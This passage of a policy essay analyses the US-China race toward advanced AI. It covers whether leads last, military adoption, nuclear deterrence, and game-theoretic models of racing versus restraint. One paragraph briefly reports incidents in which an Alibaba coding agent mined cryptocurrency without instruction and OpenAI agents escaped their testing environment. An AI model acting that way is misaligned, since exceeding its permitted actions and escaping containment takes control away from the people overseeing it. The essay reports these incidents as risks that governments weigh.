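Benchmarks also don't measure computing power. They test one copy of a model, but a country's research depends on how many copies it can run. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how fast each country can produce AI output of a given quality, and how quickly its government could redirect that capacity in an emergency. Two countries with equally good models could differ greatly on both measures.

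### Whether a lead lasts

The main reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose the quality of a country's AI doubles every year. A seven-month lead then makes the leader's AI about 1.5 times as good as its rival's (2 to the power 7/12). If AI systems doing the research shorten the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes it 128 times as good. The follower still reaches each level seven months late, so the importance of being first depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible in that time.

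Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive mismatch, the 1991 Gulf War, involved weapons 20 to 30 years apart. To create that gap in eight months, AI would have to speed up military research by a factor of 30 to 45. Even at a tenfold speedup, the leader would need a head start of two to three years. None of the measurements above comes close to that, although a lead could grow once the speedup began.

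Progress has accelerated, but by much less than that. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch notes that the change coincided with models that reason step by step and with more use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The acceleration may reflect better ideas from human researchers. Claude's large share of Anthropic's coding is more direct evidence that AI speeds up research, but a laboratory that writes code faster may still have to wait for chips and for its experiments to finish.

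Copying makes a lead harder to keep. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. The Decoder suggests that the poor hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the accusation. Distillation could explain those results if the American models refused most requests for help with hacking, since Kimi K3 would then have had few such answers to learn from. Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, since about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. Under either explanation, Chinese companies can be expected to keep catching up with released models, so it hardly matters to the length of an American lead which one is right.

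However, a company can't distill a model it has no access to, so American laboratories could prevent distillation of their best models by keeping them for internal research. Theft would remain possible, and Graylin cites reports that unauthorized people gained access to Claude Mythos. Open-weight models spread abilities even more widely, because no government can recall a model once a company has published it, and every state and criminal group can use it. But such a release only brings everyone up to the level of the published model.

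A neutral body trying to find out whether leads last would need to know when each laboratory finished its models, as well as when it released them. The claim that leads last would look strong if the gap in ability kept widening over several generations of models while AI did most of the research. It would look weak if Chinese laboratories kept reaching each level within months, before the leader had gained anything permanent.

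### From a better model to a stronger army

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power*, a study of how general-purpose technologies change armed forces, that inventing a technology first is different from using it first. Their main case is electricity, whose military effects were broad but slow to arrive because they depended on advances across civilian industry. They expect AI to follow a similar path and to favor countries with a strong industrial base in AI. On this view, a country could be months behind in AI research and still lead in military use of it.

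The American military's experience gives some support to this. Graylin writes that approving a model for classified work can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If so, the delay between the model's release and its use in war was more than twice the eight-month gap CAISI measured between the two countries. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, that advanced AI is no use to a military that can't adopt it.

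James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, adds in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI can't eliminate the steps between an idea and a working weapon. People still have to build factories, train workers and settle thousands of small disputes inside large organizations. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, which depends more on how well it governs itself than on whether it had AGI first.

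Cyberattacks are the main exception. Exploiting a flaw that a model finds in software or cryptography doesn't require a factory, and the model's owner could do it within days. We can therefore learn little from evidence about electricity about the capability in which the American lead seems largest. For everything else, the useful measurement would be how long each country's armed forces take to bring a new model into service. If AI cut that time from years to weeks in only one country, the argument from slow diffusion would be much weaker.

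### Whether a lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons at once and intercept any that survived. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues in detail that a large AI lead could make such an attack possible by the mid-2030s.

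He argues that the obstacle has always been cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which makes missile defense unaffordable. But if AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, the leader might be able to afford radar satellites that detect submarines by their wakes, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices.

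Pimpale's numbers don't quite support his description of interception as a bargain. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. But his description uses a price of $100,000, a hundredfold cut.

Even the tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies that spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on making and launching their products and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that parts would get much cheaper too. An instrument that helps satellites orient themselves can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of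 components.

A bigger problem for his argument is that satellite fleets take years to build. A rival eight months behind would soon have cheap engineering of its own and could use it to build more missiles and decoys. An AI lead therefore threatens a nuclear deterrent only if it lasts for years, so the claim that being first is decisive depends on a lead that long.

Fearon thinks a disarming strike would remain a terrible gamble even for a country with superintelligence, because thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose the attacker must destroy 200 targets and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 13 percent (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per target it rises to 82 percent, which leaves almost one chance in five that the defender has something left to strike back with.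 Missile defenses would improve the attacker's odds, but the attacker couldn't test them at full scale either.

The defender also has many cheap ways to make the attacker's job harder. It can deploy more decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, or move missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy ships can't follow. If missiles stopped working, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon adds that winning on the battlefield wouldn't be enough, since the losing side could always raise the risk of nuclear war. The United States is vastly stronger than North Korea but has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

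Fearon has the stronger case for the next several years, but it depends on the defender noticing the danger in time. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, navies would have sensors otherwise expected around 2130, and some of the American submarines now on order would not yet have gone on their first patrol. A country that planned its fleet around the normal pace of science could find its deterrent weakened before it could build a replacement.

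Nobody can prove in advance that a disarming strike would work, but observers can test the capabilities it would require. A navy could try to track its own submarines continuously while their crews did everything possible to hide. If it failed year after year, there would be much less reason to fear a decisive advantage. If it succeeded, and interceptors also became cheaper than the missiles they stop, Fearon's confidence would be hard to sustain.

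### What a gradual advantage would change

Pruet and colleagues see much less reason for a permanently trailing country to attack if AI improves gradually than if it abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage. In an illustration with invented numbers, attacking does the laggard 50 units of harm but is certain to stop the leader's project. An attack never makes sense if coming second does only 10 units of harm, but if coming second does 90, an attack makes sense once the laggard thinks the leader has more than a 56 percent chance of success (50 ÷ 90).

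A gradual advantage therefore weakens both the case for racing and the case that racing leads to war. Supporters of a race can't consistently assume an abrupt advantage when they describe the benefits of winning and a gradual one when they describe the danger. Their critics are also inconsistent if they dismiss decisive advantage as a fantasy and then predict that China would start a war to prevent it.

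Still, Frelinger and Mueller argue that expecting such an advantage is dangerous in itself. Pimpale likewise expects governments that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons and allow less time to decide whether to launch, long before anyone has the satellites and interceptors he describes.

The present situation lies between the two cases. Pruet and colleagues call AI "spiky" when it is extraordinary in narrow areas such as cybersecurity, and the December discoveries fit that description. The discoveries are nowhere near enough to disarm China. But Chinese officials now know that the US government has learned of weaknesses in cryptography that China may be using, and they have to decide how to respond without knowing which algorithms to distrust.

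## Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust?

Suppose both governments would rather hold back together than race each other. If each would still race to get ahead when it felt sure the other was holding back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each would hold back in that case, they are in a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or an assurance game.

Reassurance can end a trust dilemma, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that believes its rival's promise not to race has even more reason to race itself. In that case, an agreement would have to change what each side gains by racing.

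### The RAND model

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets out a simple model in which either a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust can arise. Two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from managing risks. One of them gets AGI first, which is worth *A*, and the other comes second, which is worth *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AGI.

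"Holding back" here means only declining to cut corners, which is much less than a pause. In the model, a country that holds back alone also incurs the whole of *c*, even if it comes first.

Let *M* be the average of *A* and *B*, and let *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If a country accelerates while its rival holds back, its chance of first place rises by 0.5 − *x*. First place is worth *A* − *B* more than second, so before counting the danger, the country gains *g* and its rival loses *g*.

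The table gives one country's payoffs. The first two columns of numbers use *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, so *M* = 60 and *g* = 0.2 × 80 = 16. The last column changes *B* to −100.

| This country, rival | Payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 | *c* = 25, *B* = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, holds back | *M* | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Races, holds back | *M* + *g* − *c* | 66 | 51 | 15 |
| Races, races | *M* − *c* | 50 | 35 | −25 |
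| Holds back, races | *M* − *g* − *c* | 34 | 19 | −65 |

If the rival races, racing is always the better reply, since *M* − *c* is more than *M* − *g* − *c*. If the rival holds back, the better reply depends on whether *g* or *c* is larger. With *c* = 10, racing then yields 66 and holding back yields 60, so each country races whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. With *c* = 25, racing against a rival that holds back yields 51 and holding back yields 60, so the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to.

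### How much trust is enough

A government can't be certain what its rival will do. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the rival holding back. Its expected payoffs are then:

- holding back: *qM* + (1 − *q*)(*M* − *g* − *c*) = *M* − (1 − *q*)(*g* + *c*)
- racing: *q*(*M* + *g* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)(*M* − *c*) = *M* − *c* + *qg*

Holding back is at least as good as racing when *qc* ≥ *g*, or *q* ≥ *g*/*c*. With *g* = 16 and *c* = 25, the threshold is 0.64, so a government that is 70 percent confident in its rival should hold back, and one that is 60 percent confident should race. If *c* is 10 instead, the threshold is 1.6. No probability can be that high, so the government should race however confident it is in its rival.

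The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the names of the games depend only on the order of the payoffs. The size of the payoffs determines how much trust is required. With *c* = 17, the game is still a trust dilemma, but each side needs to be 94 percent sure that the other will cooperate, so a diplomat would find it hardly easier to work with than a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 50, 32 percent is enough.

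Trust matters in this model because the danger is shared. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of competition between AI developers, puts the risk of disaster only on those who ignore safety. If *c* fell only on the country that raced, each country would hold back whenever *c* exceeded *g*, whatever it expected of the other. But when the danger is shared, a country that expects the other to race is exposed to disaster even if it holds back, so it has reason to race for the prize.

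### What zero-sum belief does to the game

Abraham and colleagues assume *B* is positive, since the country that comes second can still adopt the technology. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be intolerable won't accept this assumption. If coming second is as bad as coming first is good, then *B* = −100, the prize is zero-sum, and *g* rises to 0.2 × 200 = 40.

The last column of the table shows that restraint is never rational when *c* = 25. Even a government certain that its rival would hold back should race, because racing yields 15 and holding back yields 0. The belief that second place would be ruinous was enough to turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, with no change in the danger itself.

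The shared danger would have to exceed 40 to make restraint possible again, and reach 62.5 to bring the threshold back down to 0.64. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on the size of the first-mover advantage. Convincing officials that their country can survive coming second could do as much to make an agreement possible as convincing them that AI is dangerous.

### Smaller steps

The RAND model has only two choices, but governments can also take partial measures. Suppose *B* = 20 and *c* = 25, as before, but the two countries are choosing between full speed and a modest slowdown. A country that slows down alone still has a 45 percent chance of coming first, and if both slow down they avoid 10 of the 25 units of danger.

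Now *g* is only 0.05 × 80 = 4. The threshold is still *g* divided by the danger that joint restraint avoids, so it falls to 4/10, or 0.4. A government that is 50 percent confident in its rival should refuse full restraint but accept the small step.

Small steps don't always need less trust than full restraint. If this one avoided only 5 units of danger, its threshold would be 0.8, higher than the 0.64 for full restraint. It needs less trust only if it avoids more than 6.25 units (4 ÷ 0.64). So the best opening measures remove a lot of danger relative to the advantage they put at risk.

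Smaller steps can also help when second place looks ruinous. With *B* = −100, the modest slowdown has *g* = 10. If it avoided 15 units of danger, a government should accept it when at least 67 percent confident that its rival would comply. The same government would reject full restraint however much it trusted its rival.

### Katzke and Futerman's lower threshold

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the risks of war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home make racing so dangerous. They give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. In the December 2024 version of their paper, a country that holds back alone gets 2 and the one that races gets 0. With those numbers, holding back would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. They write that a country should race if its rival does, so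 the 2 and the 0 appear to be transposed.

With the two swapped, holding back has an expected payoff of 10*q* and racing has one of 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9. A government could therefore hold back even if it thought its rival was very likely to cheat. This supports their claim that verification could be "far from perfect".

The threshold is low mostly because holding back while the rival races is worth 0, only 1 less than when both race. But Katzke and Futerman also say that being at an adversary's mercy is a worst-case outcome for a state. If that outcome is worth −10, the threshold rises to 11/19, or 0.58. If it is worth −100, the threshold rises to 0.93.

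They could reply that a race would probably end in disaster too, so racing and being left behind are almost equally bad. That view is coherent, but it means the amount of trust required depends on how much worse it is to lose the race than to run it. Katzke and Futerman expect the required trust to fall as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, but this is true only if the penalty for showing restraint while the other side races doesn't grow as well.

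Babic and Wong also call AI competition a stag hunt, because one country's use of AI models hardly limits the other's. That doesn't settle which game the two governments are playing, because the game in the *c* = 10 column of the table is a prisoner's dilemma even though the country that comes second still gets something worth having.

### When fear of a race is a reason to stop

Babic and Wong contrast the stag hunt with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Chicken can't arise under the RAND model's usual assumptions, because the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues note that a later model could change this assumption.

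Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10 if one country races and by 30 if both do, with *g* still at 16. A country that races while its rival holds back still gets 66. But if the rival races, a country gets only 30 by racing too and 34 by holding back. Each country now wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

In this game, Bessent's premise that China won't pause would be a reason for the United States to hold back. Each government would have an incentive to appear unable to stop, in the hope that the other would back down. Public vows to win are therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought the other side had already committed to racing.

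### If one country is ahead

In the RAND model, a country that holds back alone gains no safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. They also let one state start ahead, and measure the harm from catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

In a winner-takes-all contest between equal rivals where luck plays a fairly small part, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. From 1.6 to 8.9 times, the game is a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the role of luck lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

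Suppose one state would win 90 percent of the time if both went at the same speed. If the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times the value of winning, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 90 percent to 67 percent, but the leader accepts this because its own haste would be the most likely cause of a catastrophe. The laggard would probably lose if it were careful, so it accepts the risk of racing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

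This seems to show that the United States might sensibly slow down alone, but a state that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, so the pause is closer to careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's title. The result also depends on the assumption that the loser's carelessness does no harm. A trailing laboratory can also lose control of a dangerous system, and the more likely that is, the stronger the case for the RAND assumption.

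*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable when it is high.

Where these ranges begin depends on how fast safety research advances. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, pacing is possible once the hazard rate reaches 0.5, and racing stops being stable above 1. If it advances at nine tenths of top speed, these thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company gives up less growth by waiting for safety research.

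Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader close enough to the safety threshold waits while its rival races to catch up, and then the two advance together. A company that cares about its future profits may accept this, but Trump objects to it when he says that slowing down would help China catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China, but a government that values the lead for its own sake would have much less reason to follow this strategy.

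### As AGI gets closer

Governments make this choice repeatedly, and in a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round is *p*, in which case each country receives an interim payoff from ordinary progress in AI. This payoff is *C* if both hold back and *F* for a country that races alone.

Suppose first that each country chooses a pace and sticks to it. Joint restraint is then stable if

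(1 − *p*)/*p* × (*g* − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

The fraction is the odds that AGI arrives in a given round. Abraham and colleagues say cooperation is easier when *p* is high, meaning AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. By their formula, this is true only if *g* exceeds *c*.

For example, let *g* = 16 and *c* = 10, and suppose restraint earns 2 more per round than racing alone, perhaps because it prevents accidents. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the left side is 0.67 and restraint holds. At 50 percent, the left side is 6 and restraint fails. The tipping point is 25 percent, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer and the prize increasingly outweighs the other payoffs.

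The effect reverses when *c* = 25. Suppose racing alone earns a country 5 more per round than joint restraint, because its better products win customers. At a 10 percent chance of AGI, the left side is −1, which is not below −5, so the countries race for the extra earnings. At 50 percent it is −9, so they hold back. The tipping point is about 36 percent. News that AGI is near should therefore make a government more willing to hold back if it thinks the danger exceeds the advantage, and less willing if it thinks the opposite.

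Countries can also punish each other for cheating. Under a grim trigger strategy, both hold back until one races, and then both race for good. This threat can deter cheating because a country that cheats and doesn't get AGI at once will have started a race that leaves both worse off. Leaving out the interim payoffs, the threat works as long as *c* > (1 − *p*)*g*. With *g* = 16 and *c* = 10, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the threat still works while the chance of AGI in a round stays below 62.5 percent.

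A round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, the threat works if the other side would respond within about 19 months. At 20 percent a month, it has to respond within about four. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is also harder to sustain when companies keep new models to themselves for longer, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before the other side finds out. At moderate levels of risk, pacing fails once this delay passes a certain length. The delay is already a practical concern, since Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models strong enough to find weaknesses in cryptography.

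### Knowing where the rival stands

The best-known early model of an AI race suggests that more information does not always help. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams that each decide how much of their capability to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its precautions determine its chance of avoiding disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes the model as a comparison of teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

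When two teams know each other's capability, the leader can take precautions only up to the point where its rival would overtake it. Suppose taking full precautions reduces a team's capability by one unit, and enmity (how much a team minds its rival's safe victory) is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A leader that is 0.9 units ahead takes full precautions. One that is 0.45 units ahead takes half, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.09 units, the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Openness can therefore be more dangerous than secrecy between bitter enemies, because close rivals learn how small the gap between them is.

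In that model the stronger team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They found that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, and cut corners when they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead makes victory very likely. In their main illustration, openness about capability is safer unless a country half a unit ahead would win more than about 95 percent of the time.

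Their historical cases fit the theory but hardly test it, because there is just one case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private). For example, the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that the space race was close, and the government again gave priority to its delayed satellite program.

Another model Trager worked on, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, complicates the idea that a wide gap is safe. As Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the model, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The danger doesn't come from weak laggards, because in the model they use a risky technology only if they catch up with the leader.

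These results matter for any agreement between Washington and Beijing. Abraham and colleagues rightly say that cooperation depends on each government knowing whether the other is holding back. But an inspection to check this may also reveal how capable the other side is. That is harmless or even calming if a lead of a few months makes little difference, but if such a lead decides everything, confirming that China is only months behind could make both countries less careful.

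### What wargames add

Wargames put people in the position that the models describe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore many possible AI futures with few limits on their actions. Its facilitators encountered a wide range of views about how advanced AI would develop, and they write that the experience left them alternating between optimism and pessimism about the outcome. Katzke and Futerman cite it as a game in which the trailing side regularly resorted to force.

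The teams in MIRI's war games kept racing despite sabotage. In RAND's exercises, the participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, as the model predicts, because a larger advantage means a larger *g*.

This suggests that rivals can fail to cooperate even when they can see the danger. It doesn't show whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because in both it makes sense to race if the other side is racing. Organizers could find out by privately asking each team whether it would still race if it were certain the other would hold back. Even then, players may take risks that a real government would not, because they don't suffer the real consequences of losing.

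### What the models leave out

The RAND model gives both countries the same payoffs and the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that Washington puts the danger at 25 and Beijing puts it at 10, with *g* = 16 for both. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, so Washington should race too, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. The same can happen if Washington merely misjudges Beijing. If Washington thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that Beijing shares its view of the danger, it should race, because it needs a 64 percent chance to justify restraint.

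The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every four years may choose differently from a country with a long future. The leader decides whether to race, and an ambitious one might see a seizure of power at home as a benefit, even though it would be terrible for citizens.

The RAND model also simplifies timing. Countries incur *c* only when AGI arrives, although *c* is supposed to include the risk of conflict between great powers, which could break out much earlier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. This kind of risk lowers the interim payoff from racing, so restraint is easier to sustain than a model without it suggests.

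Several of the models also ignore the possibility that a slowdown could speed up safety research. Safety research advances at a fixed rate in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of rivals who may rush to act first, lists a similar assumption among its limitations. Amodei wants to slow down partly so that researchers can learn more from the AI systems they already have. If countries moved people and chips into safety work during a slowdown, restraint would be more valuable than it is in these models.

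Finally, Abraham and colleagues note that a country that lets its rival go first could learn from the rival's work. If copying were so easy that second place was worth more than first, *g* would be negative and neither country would have a reason to accelerate. Chinese companies have done well by following American ones closely, but whether their government would be content to follow all the way to AGI depends on what it thinks the leading country would do with AGI.

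## Would Washington or Beijing hold back, and for what in return?

When Bessent says that the Chinese won't pause, he could mean that they won't pause alone, or that they would refuse even if the United States paused too. China almost certainly won't pause alone, but neither will the United States. An off-ramp depends on whether both would accept a joint pause. Nobody has tested that, because neither government has publicly offered one.

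China's continued racing is weak evidence that it would reject a fair deal. Suppose a Chinese government willing to accept one would keep racing 95 percent of the time while it had no deal, and an unwilling one 99 percent of the time. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that Beijing was willing should lower that estimate only to 49 percent after seeing it race. Refusal of a public American offer of matched limits would be much stronger evidence. If a willing government would refuse such an offer 20 percent of the time and an unwilling one 90 percent, a refusal should lower the estimate from 50 percent to 18 percent.

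### What Beijing is aiming at

Employees of American laboratories had asked for tools to slow AI down, but in July *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow. China had just launched its own AI governance body in Shanghai, with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy.

Official Chinese plans focus more on spreading AI than on reaching AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Xi Jinping used similar language in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026, when he told business leaders that innovations had "empowered hundreds of trades and industries and reached millions of households" (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

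Chinese companies seem to want more than wide use of AI. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article from the week before the September summit, says Chinese laboratories are as focused on superintelligence as their American rivals. It also cites an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. Beijing may therefore emphasize wide use because it can't yet compete on equal terms for anything else. If so, its aims could change once it has more chips.

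Judging by its chip purchases, which are better evidence than speeches, Beijing seems to value self-reliance more than speed. On 20 November Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can legally get, because China was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought that industry was "probably many years behind". A government that expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years would presumably buy every chip on offer, since domestic chips would come too late.

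Chinese companies want chips more than their government's policy suggests. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that some rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and that US officials suspect one operator there, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If Beijing relies on these routes, it gives up less by turning down H200s than it appears to.

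### Chinese fears about control

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's remark commits China to very little, because every government wants to control its AI, and in China "human control" may well mean control by the Communist Party.

Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has been more specific. He told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. His position is close to that of Hendrycks and Khoja, who would draw the line at AI research without humans, and that of Amodei, the head of an American laboratory, who wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Xue is a senior adviser to the Chinese government, though, and doesn't write its rules.

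Chinese officials also have AI incidents to worry about. Alibaba disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to. In March 2026 the government warned that a popular AI agent was leaking data and banned state workers from using it. After OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control".

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Chinese officials see the United States as the main source of the danger. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote on 13 September that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyberweapons. He promised better tools for assessing AI risks and more international cooperation, especially with developing countries, but didn't mention talks with Washington. Officials who hold this view have reason to want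 American AI to slow down and Chinese AI to catch up.

Unlike the United States, China already requires developers to pass government safety and content reviews before they release a model, though Hajdari notes that the rules don't cover changes made afterwards. If Beijing wanted to hold back dangerous models, it could start by making these reviews stricter.

### The containment reading

Many Chinese commentators think American talk of slowing down is a way to contain China. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik took from the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes several of them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that American officials who reject a moratorium are defending American dominance, and that companies calling for a slowdown hope to keep competitors from catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they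 keep running," he said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't yet given them an overwhelming edge.

These speakers work on telecoms and trade, and state media chose to quote them, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese AI researchers think. Also, nothing an American could do would count against their theory, because they take refusing to slow down as a sign of a wish to dominate and offering to slow down as a sign of a wish to contain.

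A more careful version of this reading would predict that Americans will support a slowdown only if it keeps China behind. Trump's objection that slowing down would help China catch up and Amodei's essay, which paired a slowdown with tighter chip controls, both fit this prediction. Altman's one-page deal doesn't, because it would stop either country from pulling far ahead. The reading is therefore right about only some American proposals, and Beijing could find out which by asking for a slowdown without the chip controls.

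American policy has since given the containment reading more support. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to American chips in other countries. Tang reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore face extra licensing. The rule has an ordinary explanation, since it closes a loophole Congress had complained about for a year. Officials in Beijing may still find it hard to believe that the same government wants to share risks with them.

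American officials have similar suspicions about China. Beijing wants more unofficial dialogues, in which academics and retired officials discuss AI risks. Participants say these help prepare formal talks, but some American officials believe China sends spies to the dialogues.

### What Washington has shown

A Chinese official could just as easily say of the Americans what Bessent says of the Chinese, that they won't pause. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said in the week of the September summit that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of resources.

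Yet American chip policy, like Chinese policy, fits poorly with the belief that being first decides everything. A government that consistently held this belief would be unlikely to sell its rival H200 chips for a 25 percent fee. Officials also disagree among themselves, so Washington may have no settled view of what it would accept. Bessent has played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, and some senators want Congress to review licenses for chip sales to China.

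Financial pressure makes restraint harder, because AI companies have to pay for their data centers whether or not they are training new models, and investors have put in money in the expectation of much more capable ones. But a limit on training would leave companies free to sell the models they already have, and might raise their profits for a while because they would spend less on research. A joint limit would also spare each company its worst fear, that customers will leave for a rival that kept training. Investors, though, would lose more from a long freeze than from a pause of a few months.

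So far, the two governments have agreed only to restraint that wouldn't change who is ahead. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions, which Bessent said had "nothing to do with competition". Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Who is ahead in a freeze

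An agreement to slow AI development would also affect who is ahead. Suppose China is eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in the spring, and both countries normally progress at the same speed. Three limits that sound equal would then have quite different results.

| Limit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | Keeps its lead but can't extend it | Stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts |
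| Both continue at half speed | Keeps the same lead in ability | Takes 16 months to reach each American level, instead of 8 |
| Neither may go beyond today's best American model | Stops at once | Draws level after 8 months |

A freeze in place makes the leader give up its prospects, including any decisive advantage it hoped to gain, and keeps the follower in second place, so both can feel cheated by the same terms. Chinese officials have long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where they think they are behind, and they worry that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead.

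Both countries can still do better with a deal than by racing. In the earlier example, winning is worth 10, a disaster is worth −20, and joint restraint cuts the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the United States would win 80 percent of the races that end safely, racing is worth 5.2 to the United States and −0.2 to China.

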